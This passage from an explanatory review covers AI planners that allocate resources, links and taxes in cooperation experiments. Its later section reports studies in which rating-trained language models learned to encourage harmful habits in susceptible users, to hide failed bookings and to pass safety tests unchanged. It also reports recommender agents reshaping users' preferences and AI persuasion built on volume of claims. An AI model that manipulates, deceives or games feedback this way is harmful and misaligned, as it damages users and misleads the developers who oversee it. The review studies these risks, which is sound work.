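A neural network's success could also depend on something harder to see than how it treats defectors, so McKee and colleagues wrote an "encouragement" planner that uses only the two players' last choices and the round number. For example, it recommends breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last.

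In 14 new groups (224 people in total), this simple rule raised cooperation about as much as the trained planner had. RL was useful for finding the strategy, but groups did not need a neural network to benefit from it. In the flower game, too, a short hand-written rule did about as well as the planner that inspired it.

The trained planner's networks were also unusually dense, so the researchers ran two more tests with 400 people. One planner produced a similar density but ignored what players had chosen, and cooperation declined. Another made as many links as it could, and cooperation fell steeply, so more links alone do not sustain cooperation.

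These tests show that the encouraging strategy works, but they don't identify which part of it is responsible. The clustering planner differed from it in at least two ways. It cut links between defectors and cooperators from the start, and it did not try to cut links between defectors. Testing a planner that cut both kinds of link while connecting cooperators to each other would show whether the early conciliation is necessary.

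### Can agents learn ostracism?

People bring their habits of choosing partners to an experiment, which makes it hard to see where those habits come from. *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado, 2023) studied this in simulation with two RL agents and no planner. Each agent learned one policy for cooperating or defecting and another for connecting or disconnecting. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma only if both chose to connect, and otherwise each scored 0. In the game, each scored 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one cooperated, it scored −1 and the defector scored 2.

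When both agents learned everything from scratch, they ended up defecting, even if they could change their connection at every step. They also stayed connected, because a defector loses nothing by connecting.

The researchers then forced one agent to practise ostracism by connecting after its partner cooperated and disconnecting after its partner defected. This did not produce cooperation either. The ostracising agent could still defect, and both agents soon did, so there was no cooperation left to reward.

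The result changed when one agent always cooperated. If this agent had no control over the connection, its partner learned to exploit it. When both agents could decide at every step whether to connect, the cooperator learned to connect 63.4% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 39.9% of the time after its partner had defected. Mutual cooperation dipped halfway through training and then recovered. When the agents could decide only at every second step, the cooperator connected almost as often after defection as after cooperation, and cooperation collapsed. A tit-for-tat agent hardly needed ostracism, because it could retaliate within the game.

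In these 2023 simulations, ostracism protected cooperation that another tendency had started. Human groups usually start out cooperating, since about two-thirds of people cooperated in the first round of both network experiments. But the simulations can't test conciliation, because they have only two agents. When one disconnects, no other cooperator is available to take the defector in.

### Evidence since 2023

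Later simulations suggest that the planner's success depends on how much people imitate higher earners. Chen and Heydari (2024), in *Adaptive Network Intervention for Complex Systems*, trained another RL planner to add and delete links, this time among simulated agents that imitate higher earners. The planner selects one agent and then the other end of the link, so it never has to compare all possible pairs at once. When agents imitated one another only a little, the planner formed a core of cooperators with a periphery, much like the networks in the human experiment. When they imitated a lot, defection spread and the network thinned out into chains. A lenient planner lets defectors earn well, which does harm if other agents copy them.

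In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) prompted four small language models to play the network game in groups of eight and decide which links to keep. The study used no RL or human players. In mixed groups, Mistral cooperated in at least 94% of its choices and Phi3 in at most 37%. Even prompting the models to maximise their own wealth raised their cooperation from 65% to 89%, close to the 93% they reached when prompted to maximise society's wealth. A planner trained on such players could learn little about how people respond to incentives.

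In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), the AI was a potential partner and had no control over anyone else's links. Across three experiments, 975 people chose between human partners and bots powered by a language model. The bots behaved more generously, but people came to prefer them only with experience.

No one seems to have independently replicated the results of the trained planner or tested it in the field. In 2026, Fu and colleagues still described experiments with language-model agents in human networks as future work. Social media platforms already recommend connections, but cooperation is harder to observe there than in a game that records one choice per round. McKee and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work in very large networks. They also note that refusing a recommendation is not the same as opting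 out of the planner, and ask who should direct and pay for such a system. Shirado and Christakis are concerned that bots which encourage tight clusters might also encourage groupthink and echo chambers.

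## Deciding who receives what

A planner can change how much money players have without changing the links between them. It can pay or tax the players, or decide how to divide a shared fund.

### Paying and taxing artificial agents

Baumann's planner, which anticipates the next learning step of simulated agents, handed out rewards and fines. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 4 and a lone cooperator 0. Defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, so a reward of more than 1 for cooperating or a fine of more than 1 for defecting makes cooperation the better choice. The planner began by rewarding cooperators, which requires few rewards while few players cooperate. Once most of them did, it switched to fining defectors. The amounts it handed out then fell towards zero, because hardly anyone defected.

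Baumann also tried two other games. In Chicken, a player does better by defecting only if the other player cooperates, and in Stag Hunt only if the other player defects. The table shows how often both players cooperated in these 2022 simulations.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Planner that can only redistribute | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
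| 4,000 episodes after the planner stops | 0.5% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

A planner that can only redistribute rewards does worst in Stag Hunt, where the best remedy is to make mutual cooperation more rewarding for both players. The planners described below have the same restriction, since they can only divide up what the players produce. Baumann's planner also had access to the agents' exact expected rewards. When it had to estimate them from play, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma reached only 61.3%.

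In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) used RL to train a planner to set income taxes in a small simulated economy. Four RL agents with different skills gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses to earn coins. The planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket in each of ten tax periods, and the agents get the revenue back in equal shares. The planner's reward is a measure of equality multiplied by productivity. In these simulations, it raised that product by 16% compared with taxes based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. A later version of the paper (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) reports a 12% gain in one of its simulated worlds. It also tests the method in an economy simple enough for Saez's formula to be optimal, where the planner set nearly the same taxes as the formula.

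Agents in the 2020 simulations learned to avoid some tax by alternating between high and low incomes, under both Saez's taxes and the planner's. This works when the tax rate is lower on higher income. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins earned in a period and 20% on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 100 in tax, but one that earns 200 in one period and nothing in the other pays 70.

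The 2020 study also tested one of the planner's tax schedules on paid participants in the USA. They played without trading, because the researchers found no trading interface that people could use well enough. The schedule produced about the same balance of equality and productivity as Saez's taxes, so there was no sign of the 16% advantage. However, it did better than the other tax systems on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to poorer players. People also blocked one another's access to wood and stone, which the agents had not learned to do. The researchers excluded 14 of the 125 games because productivity was very low and they thought players had probably lost their connection or stopped taking part. Taxes can also affect productivity, so excluding these games may have biased the results.

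*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of the tax systems depends on how the researchers measure welfare and on the responses that the simulation leaves out. The human test supports both points.

### Three ways to divide a fund

Koster and colleagues (2022) put a planner in charge of the fund in the coin game. One player receives 10 coins per round, and the other three all receive the same amount, 10 or fewer. The planner only decides what share of the enlarged fund each player gets, and can't create or destroy money.

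The researchers compared the planner with three rules from political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times their own contribution. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins that they contributed, so that nobody gains or loses from having started rich or poor:

payout = fund × (own fraction ÷ sum of all four fractions).

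Suppose the richer player contributes 5 of 10 coins and each of the others contributes both of their coins. The fund is then 1.6 × 11 = 17.6 coins.

| Rule | Payout to the richer player | Payout to each poorer player |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a weakness. The equal split leaves the social dilemma in place. The libertarian rule removes it, since every coin contributed earns its owner a profit of 0.6, but it keeps the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player subsidises the others. Even if all four contribute everything, the richer player puts in 10 coins and gets back only 6.4, while the others put in 2 each and also get 6.4.

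People responded to these incentives in a 2022 experiment with 756 participants. The richer player's contributions fell over ten rounds under the equal split and rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, poorer players quickly learned to contribute more, but the richer player did not, which kept the fund small.

Koster and colleagues also built a family of rules by combining elements of these three. They held a tournament in which virtual players voted on pairs of rules. The liberal egalitarian rule won, so the researchers trained the planner to beat it.

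### A rule trained to win votes

The planner observes each player's starting coins and contribution in the current round and chooses how to divide the fund. It has no memory of earlier rounds. Its reward in training was the number of virtual players who preferred its rule to the liberal egalitarian one.

In the test with people, each group first played ten rounds with an equal split, then, in random order, ten under the planner's rule and ten under a rival rule. Nobody explained the rules to them. The players then voted on which of the two rules to use in a final block of four rounds, also for money. Each rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the four votes, so three votes gave it a 75% chance, and nobody could gain by voting strategically.

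| Rival rule | Votes for the planner's rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 54.5% |

The planner's rule beat the first two rival rules at every level of initial inequality. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, which the planner had also trained against, it won 64.5% of the vote when everyone started with 10 coins and 54.5% when starting amounts differed moderately. In the most unequal groups, where redistribution mattered most, it got 47.4%, which is not reliably different from a tie.

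When everyone starts with the same number of coins, contributing a larger fraction means contributing more coins, so the liberal egalitarian rule pays the same as the libertarian rule. Neither gives players a reason to free ride, yet players preferred the planner's rule by a large margin, most likely because of how it treated low contributors. The planner followed a broadly liberal egalitarian policy but returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. If one player puts in 3 coins and gets nothing back, the other three have an extra 4.8 coins to share. A generous player could therefore earn more than 1.6 coins for each coin contributed, and could also see free riders penalised.

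Koster and colleagues then compared the planner with human referees. They recruited 61 people who had already played the game and trained them for about an hour to divide the fund among virtual players. These referees earned £2 for every vote they won. Another 244 people played one game under a human referee and one under the planner, in groups where one player started with 10 coins and the others with 4. The planner won 62.4% of the votes. The human referees were less willing to give the richer player a low payout, and they gave too little reward to poorer players who contributed a large share of their coins.

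The referees had the advantage of remembering what players had done in earlier rounds. The liberal egalitarian rule, which people also designed, roughly tied with the planner in the most unequal groups. The experiment therefore shows that the planner could beat people improvising round by round after an hour's practice, but not that it could beat the best rule people have thought of.

### A pool that can run out

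In the coin game, the fund starts from zero every round, so a bad round does no lasting damage. In the flower game, which Koster and colleagues published in 2025, the pool carries over between rounds. The planner in this game also has a memory, and its reward is surplus instead of votes.

Once players have decided how many flowers to return, the pool becomes

new pool = the smaller of 200 and (old pool − flowers offered + 1.4 × flowers returned).

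The researchers wrote their comparison rules as one formula with a setting w between 0 and 1:

offer = w × (pool ÷ 4) + (1 − w) × pool × (player's last return ÷ everyone's last returns).

Players receive equal offers when w is 1, and offers proportional to what they last returned when w is 0. The mixed rule sets w to 0.5. In the first round, everyone receives the same amount.

Suppose the pool starts at 200 flowers, so each player receives 50, and they return 40, 40, 20 and 0. The 100 returned flowers grow to 140, which is the new pool.

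| Player | Returned | Kept | Next offer, equal | Next offer, mixed | Next offer, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40 | 10 | 35 | 45.5 | 56 |
| Ben | 40 | 10 | 35 | 45.5 | 56 |
| Cara | 20 | 30 | 35 | 31.5 | 28 |
| Dan | 0 | 50 | 35 | 17.5 | 0 |

Under the equal rule, Dan now receives the same offer as Ann, even though he has earned five times as much. Under the proportional rule, Dan receives nothing, so he has nothing to return and will never receive anything again. Cara receives half of Ann's offer, so she would have to return all of it to match Ann returning half of hers.

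In the first experiment, 40 groups played under each of these three rules and 40 under the RL planner. Games lasted 40 rounds, though the players didn't know this. Under the equal rule, only 5% of the groups still had a pool at the end, compared with 30% under the mixed rule. In all those groups, all four players were still receiving offers. Under the proportional rule, 60% of the pools survived, but never with all four players. The pool often ended up supporting a single person, who could no longer free ride on others.

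Under the planner, 65% of the pools survived. Koster and colleagues report that 55% "of these" still had all four players, which would be about 36% of all games. The 55% may instead refer to all 40 games, since it matches 22 of 40 but no whole number of the 26 surviving pools. Either way, the planner sustained the pool with all four players more often than any of the three rules did.

Koster and colleagues report that the planner's groups also earned a surplus about 150% larger than that of groups under the proportional rule, the best of the other three. The published test statistic implies that a random group under the planner would earn more than a random group under the proportional rule about 71% of the time. The Gini coefficient was just over 0.2 with the planner and just under 0.4 with the proportional rule. It was lower, around 0.1, under the equal and mixed rules, but mainly because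 most of those pools collapsed and left everyone with little.

Among games that lasted to the end, those with a higher surplus were more unequal under the proportional rule but more equal under the planner, even though the planner's reward did not depend on equality. This makes sense if the planner's best games were the ones where all four players stayed in and kept the pool full.

### What the planner learned to do

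The planner divided the pool more equally when it was large and favoured the players who returned most when it was small. To check that the pool's size caused this, the researchers gave the planner false information about the size in games with virtual players. The planner became harsher when the reported pool was small and more generous when it was large.

It also shut out players who returned little or nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds. It then made them a fairly generous offer, which gave them something to return. Koster and colleagues compare this with forgiving versions of tit-for-tat, which punish defection but soon cooperate again.

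Under the proportional rule, the offer a player receives depends entirely on what that player returned last time. The planner's offers were more closely linked to what players returned in the same round, after seeing the offer. The researchers take this as a sign that the planner used generous offers to encourage people to return more. Some of this link would arise anyway, because players cannot return more flowers than they receive.

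### A rule that fits on one line

A neural network that follows such a strategy is hard to explain to the people it governs. Koster and colleagues therefore kept the formula for the comparison rules but let w depend on the size of the pool:

w = (pool ÷ 200)²².

Because the exponent is so high, w stays close to 0 until the pool is nearly full. The table shows the effect on a player who returned nothing in the previous round.

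| Pool | w | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
| 170 | 0.03 | 1.2 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 200 | 1 | 50 |

With 140 flowers in the pool, Ann, Ben and Cara receive almost exactly what the proportional rule would give them. Dan receives a hundredth of a flower, which effectively excludes him because players can return only whole flowers. But if the other three now return 80% of their offers every round, the pool grows to 157 and then to about 175. Dan misses two rounds, then receives about 2 flowers, and about 24 the round after, even if he still returns nothing. Simulations suggested that a lower exponent would do worse, because it readmits players while the pool is still small and their offers are too small for them to participate meaningfully.

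This rule doesn't remove the temptation to free ride. If the other three always returned 80% and Dan never returned anything, he would earn about 20 flowers per round on average and they would earn about 11 each. If he also returned 80%, he would earn 10. Under the proportional rule, Dan would keep 50 flowers once and then get nothing. A player who keeps two-sevenths of a 50-flower offer each round earns more than that in four rounds. A purely selfish player would therefore have more reason to cooperate under the proportional rule.

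People behaved differently. When they played under the simple rule in the second experiment, they produced more surplus than under the proportional rule and ended up with less inequality than under either that rule or the planner. As in the network game, people continued to cooperate without a harsh penalty for defectors.

In the third experiment, the retrained planner produced a higher surplus than the simple rule but also more inequality. By the same conversion as before, a group under the retrained planner would earn more than a group under the simple rule about 61% of the time and be more unequal about 76% of the time. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much one values equality, which was not part of the planner's reward.

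### Playing the game again

Forty rounds may be too few for people to work out how to exploit a planner. In the fourth experiment, groups played three games in a row, under either the retrained planner or the proportional rule, to give them more time to find a way. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round, so players could not know which round would be the last.

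The planner's advantage grew as players gained experience. The published statistics imply that a group under the planner would earn more than a group under the proportional rule about 64% of the time in the first game, 82% in the second and 89% in the third. Surplus under the planner also rose from game to game, whereas it would have fallen if players had been discovering a weakness in the planner.

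The players under the proportional rule even had extra help from their instructions, which explained that the pool would last indefinitely if everyone kept 29% of each offer and would shrink if everyone kept more. The instructions also explained that one player alone could earn more by exceeding 29%, which may have given some players the idea of doing so. The experiment did not include the simple rule, so it does not show whether groups would also improve under that rule or learn to exploit it as Dan could.

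### Which rule people preferred

After the third experiment, players used a five-point scale to rate the "manager" that had controlled their pool. The simple rule got higher ratings than the retrained planner for fairness, ease of understanding and encouraging cooperation, and its players were more willing to play with the same manager again. The planner's groups had earned more, so the ratings did not simply follow earnings.

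However, the two sets of players had received very different instructions. Players under the simple rule read that the manager would give flowers to everyone when the field was full, and would favour those who had reinvested the most when it was nearly empty. Players under the planner read only that the manager aimed to help all players make as much money as possible. Koster and colleagues deliberately made this second description less informative.

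People naturally found a rule easier to understand after someone had explained it to them. The explanation may also have affected the other ratings, because a player who suddenly receives nothing may accept this if they know it follows from a low pool, but resent it if it seems arbitrary. The lower inequality under the simple rule could also explain why players thought it fairer. Each player rated only one manager, so nobody compared the two directly.

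A neural network has no short and exact description, and this difference is arguably the whole point of a simple rule. The researchers could still have told players in general terms that the planner shared more equally when the pool was large and shut people out only briefly. Giving that description to some groups, and the vague one to some groups under the simple rule, would show how much of the preference comes from the explanation and how much from the rule.

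The 2022 study suggests that a rule can seem clear without being explained. Nobody described the rules to the players, yet they rated the planner's rule as more transparent and predictable than the equal split, which was the simplest rule. Perhaps a rule seems clearer to people when their own contributions visibly change what they receive.

### Dividing many overlapping pools

Outside the laboratory, people often share several resources, each with different neighbours. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) simulated this with 50 players on a network and no human participants. Each player is the centre of a pool shared with all their neighbours, so a player with four neighbours belongs to five pools. Cooperators contribute to every pool they belong to, the contributions grow by up to half, and the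 planner divides each pool among its members.

A simulated player needs at least one unit of resources for each pool in order to cooperate. One who falls below this level is stuck with defecting until more resources arrive. At each step, players pick a neighbour at random and may copy that neighbour's strategy, with probability

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is how much more the neighbour earned. A player copies a neighbour with equal earnings half the time, and one who earned 2 more 88% of the time.

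The equal and proportional rules failed much as they did in the flower game. Equal division drove cooperation and resources almost to zero. Proportional division held cooperation at around 50% but trapped defectors in poverty, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. On networks where a few players have many neighbours and most have few, an RL planner raised cooperation to nearly 100%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

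That result came from 200-step games on networks used in the planner's training. When Oin and colleagues ran the planner for 20,000 steps on newly generated networks, it became unstable on two of the four network types. Cooperation rose at first and later declined, while inequality increased.

A simpler rule based on the planner's behaviour worked better, sustaining high cooperation on all four types of new network. Oin and colleagues found that they could closely approximate each of the planner's decisions as a blend of dividing the pool equally, dividing it in proportion to contributions, and giving it to the player at its centre. Their rule chooses the blend based on how many neighbours the central player has and how rich the pool's members are on average. When the central player has few neighbours, the rule sometimes lets that player keep more. When the central player has a middling number,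 it mostly rewards contributions. When the central player is among the best connected, it divides the pool more equally if the members are rich.

It also left about as little inequality as equal division would if everybody cooperated. Some inequality would remain even then, because players with more neighbours draw from more pools, however fairly each pool is divided.

The results agree only in part with those from the flower game. Koster and colleagues' simple rule shares equally when the pool is full and rewards contributors when it is low. On networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, Oin and colleagues' planner gave the most weight to equal shares, about 40%, where players were poorest. Elsewhere its allocation was at least 87% proportional. This may be because poor players in the network game lose all ability to cooperate, so helping them early preserves future contributors.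 Sharing more equally when resources are plentiful may therefore be specific to the flower game.

The planner also needed a lot of guidance to learn. Without it, all eight training runs failed, and cooperation averaged 5%. When the planner learned partly by imitating the equal and proportional rules, cooperation reached 61%. Adding a rule like Koster and colleagues', which shifts between the two according to the size of the pool, brought seven of eight runs above 90%. The imitation stopped halfway through training, so the planner could then go beyond these rules, but its early learning relied on a rule that researchers had already taken from an earlier planner.

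These results also don't show how people would react. Oin and colleagues' players follow one fixed rule for copying higher earners, whereas many participants in the experiments with people cooperated even when free riding would have earned them more. Oin and colleagues name experiments with human participants as a next step.

### From online games to real resources

Koster and colleagues recruited only online participants from the UK and the USA for both studies. They collected no demographic information in the 2025 study, so they could not check whether the planner worked better for some kinds of people than others. They excluded about 10% of the flower games because a player had dropped out. If people who felt badly treated were more likely to quit, excluding those games would make a planner look better than it was.

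The stakes were small. A flower was worth £0.008, so Dan's decision to keep all 50 would earn him 40p. A player shut out for two rounds loses pennies and is bored for a minute or so. A similar pause in wages, benefits or fishing rights could leave someone unable to pay the rent, and that person might not be willing to contribute afterwards.

The game also gives the planner more control and better information than any real authority has. The planner sees exactly what everyone returns. Players can't take flowers without an offer, hide what they have kept, talk to one another or leave for another pool. Koster and colleagues point out that in the usual version of the problem, people take what they want from the common resource, whereas here the planner in effect sets quotas. In a fishery, the planner would have to enforce those quotas, and some crews would under-report their catch, much as the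 simulated taxpayers rearranged their incomes.

RL has had some use in allocation problems outside such games. Zheng and colleagues cite work from 2017 and 2020 on matching sellers to buyers' searches at Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and on internet advertising at Baidu, a Chinese search company. These are markets rather than groups trying to sustain a shared resource. Zheng and colleagues do not endorse their tax schedule for any real economy. Koster and colleagues present the 2022 method as a way to design policies, with elected representatives then deciding whether to adopt them.

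For a first trial outside the laboratory, Koster and colleagues suggest auctions, recommendation algorithms, amusement park queues, and incentives for contributing to online communities. They look for settings where data on people's behaviour already exist and a planner can experiment safely. An online community that rewards its contributors could meet both conditions. Its members would also know one another and be able to complain or leave, unlike players in the flower game.

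## When influence works against people

The planners in the coin game and the flower game earned reward for votes and surplus, which the players also had reason to want. RL would have worked the same way if the researchers had rewarded a planner for keeping people online or for steering money to one player. Even a reward that looks harmless, such as user satisfaction, can teach an agent to harm people, because the agent can change how they respond.

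### Preferences that an agent can change

In Harvest, an apple is worth 1 whatever the agents do. A person's click or rating depends on the person's tastes, beliefs and mood, all of which an agent may affect. In simplified form, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, write the total reward as

total = R(a₁; θ₁) + R(a₂; θ₂) + R(a₃; θ₃) + …

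where aₜ is the agent's action at step t and θₜ is the person's state of mind at that step. Since θ₂ depends partly on a₁, the agent can raise the total in two ways. It can do what the person already likes, or it can turn the person into someone who gives higher scores. Nothing in the formula favours the first. Recommender systems that learn by RL from clicks have roughly this objective.

Suppose a recommender can either show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Seeing them once turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his old views if the recommender stops showing them.

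| Bob's state of mind | Score for leaving him alone | Score for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Over n steps, an agent that always leaves Bob alone receives a total reward of 10n. An agent that always shows him conspiracy theories receives −100 on the first step and 100 on each later step, for a total of 100n − 200. After three steps the totals are 30 and 100, so the best policy is to change Bob, although he would have objected at the start. If the interaction has no fixed end and the agent discounts later rewards, changing him yields more reward whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.55.

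Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible states of mind and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the person's average score after the change can exceed the best average available without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change, because the later gains eventually outweigh the initial loss.

Making the agent short-sighted is only a partial remedy. With a two-step horizon, changing Bob earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20, so the agent leaves him alone. But a short-sighted agent will also serve clickbait, which gets clicks today but loses the user's trust later. An agent with a longer horizon would take that loss into account.

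Carroll and colleagues give another example with exactly the same scores as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more of them. It seems obvious that Bob's original preferences should count, but in Diana's case many people would side with the later preference. Others would call the nudge paternalistic. Because the scores are the same in both cases, no formula based only on them can protect Bob and also allow the nudge for Diana.

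The difference must lie in something the scores don't measure. It may be consent, since people who sign up for a trainer usually expect it to push them a little, or it may be whether the influence informs people or bypasses their judgment. Neither is easy to turn into a reward. In Overcooked, Hong and colleagues' agent blocked the onions to get its partner to make tomato soup, but the same tactic could serve a worse purpose. Carroll and colleagues describe a variant in which the agent blocks the plates until a person who enjoys serving soup comes to prefer carrying onions, because onions offer more chances to score.

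### Manipulation learned from ratings

Language models can learn such tactics from users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in simulation, with other language models playing the users and rating the replies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model already trained for safety by its developer. Their RL procedure made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. They repeated this with fresh conversations until ratings stopped rising.

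| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a flight, table or event | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good short-term experience after taking the risk | To leave out the drawbacks |
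| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well in nearly all conversations, apart from some of its advice on risky choices and a tendency to agree with users about politics. In these 2024 simulations, harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training and became more extreme with further training. Models of up to 27 billion parameters from another family, Gemma 2, also became much more harmful.

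Most real people would not like a therapist encouraging them to gamble, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy chats with only a minority of susceptible users. The rest gave high ratings to sound advice. If 2% of users are susceptible, and a reply scores 1 when the user likes it and 0 otherwise, giving everyone sound advice scores 0.98 on average and encouraging everyone's bad habits scores 0.02. Telling the two groups apart and encouraging bad habits only in the susceptible users scores 1.

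Each conversation came with a description of the user, and the model learned to encourage harmful habits in people whose descriptions suggested they were easily led, while giving the others proper advice. It still did this when the descriptions of susceptible users did not call them gullible.

A developer could easily miss such behaviour. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, models trained on ratings often scored no worse than before training, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ at all. When the researchers asked a trained model to reason before it replied, its reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as being good for the user.

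Two remedies worked poorly. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data, they only slightly reduced the harm in the therapy chats. They also improved the model's scores on the safety tests, which made it look safer than it was.

The second was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

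Williams and colleagues did not test their models on real users, which would have been expensive and, in the therapy setting, hard to justify. They concede that the feedback about risky choices was unrealistic. The targeting result is harder to dismiss because it requires only that a few people reward bad advice. They also cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who judged their answers to factual and coding questions.

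### Persuading real people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how far language models can shift real people's opinions. The researchers prompted the models but gave them no special training in persuasion. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how much further opinions moved after these discussions than after a neutral chat.

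| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours, and they could win up to £1,000. Their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them.

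In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6p per person and the AI raised them by 21.3p. Among people who answered the opinion questions again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect. A short-lived effect might still be useful to a campaign that needs one vote or one payment.

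Speed and volume seem to explain much of the AI's lead. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, the average number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, true or false, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants also had almost no sense of when a partner was misleading them, as the correlation between the share of false claims and the feeling that the partner had lied was 0.05. These are associations, and the experiment did not vary the number of claims separately from length and speed, so they don't prove that false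 claims persuade as well as true ones.

If a developer used shifts in people's opinions as a reward, RL would probably favour whatever persuaded them. If false claims persuade people as much as true ones, the reward would not encourage accuracy. In simulated games, language models trained by RL have learned to mislead a partner and to sway votes. Hackenburg and colleagues have released only 24 example conversations, partly because others could use the full set to train persuasive models.

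Some AI models in the study were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so the choice of model matters. Persuasion can also leave people better informed, and many would welcome more money for a children's charity. Whether influence from a persuader or a planner is harmful depends heavily on the goal and the methods used.

### The dispute over planners

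Defenders of planners can argue that every institution shapes behaviour, including markets, taxes and elections, and that people learn to free ride even when a common fund is split equally. Tacchetti and colleagues argue that studying AI-designed rules is a way to discover their risks, but they accept that such rules are not ready for real use. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and several helped to build the planners they review. If every institution shapes behaviour, a group cannot have rules without influence, but this does not settle who may choose the rules or whether the people living under them have agreed.

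One answer is to train the planner to win votes. Koster and colleagues did this, and real players voted for its rule. But a majority can vote to take from a minority, and the planner trained on "rational" players had learned to favour the poorer majority in much this way. Tacchetti and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest choosing participants more carefully and using better voting rules. They add that training on votes leaves out deliberation and representative leadership, which also give democratic decisions their legitimacy. People who know their behaviour will be used to train a planner might also act differently to get a rule that suits them.

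Voting after a trial raises Bob's problem again. If living under a rule changes what people want, their votes partly measure how much the rule has changed them. People's preferences are unlikely to change over ten rounds of a coin game, but they might after ten years under a welfare system.

Being able to refuse a planner's advice, as people could in McKee and colleagues' network game, protects them only partly. Someone who ignores every suggestion still plays in a network that the planner has shaped through everyone else's choices. An employee or a benefit claimant may also have no realistic way to leave, whereas participants in an experiment have agreed to take part and can quit.

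Explainable rules help people object. Zheng and colleagues' planner proposed taxing lower incomes at up to 80%, a higher rate than it set for larger incomes, and anyone can read that schedule and reject it. But a readable rule can still be unfair, and although players preferred the explainable rule in the flower game, they had little to lose. A planner rewarded for compliance could also entrench a discriminatory norm, just as simulated agents learned to enforce a ban on harmless berries.

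Votes, refusals and explanations usually come after somebody has chosen the objective. In the flower game, the researchers chose surplus and left out equality. A government or company running such a planner would make a political choice when it wrote the reward. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar concern about persuasion, where companies could gain power by deciding which positions their models promote.

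### What safeguards would catch

Disclosure would stop an AI from passing as a human canvasser, and people need it in order to consent. It probably wouldn't make them much harder to influence. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive, and Mutzner and colleagues found no detectable effect of an AI label on contributions. The user whose booking failed already knows that the assistant is a chatbot but doesn't have the record of the failed booking. Disclosing what an agent has done, or what its reward is, would therefore often be more useful than disclosing that it is an AI.

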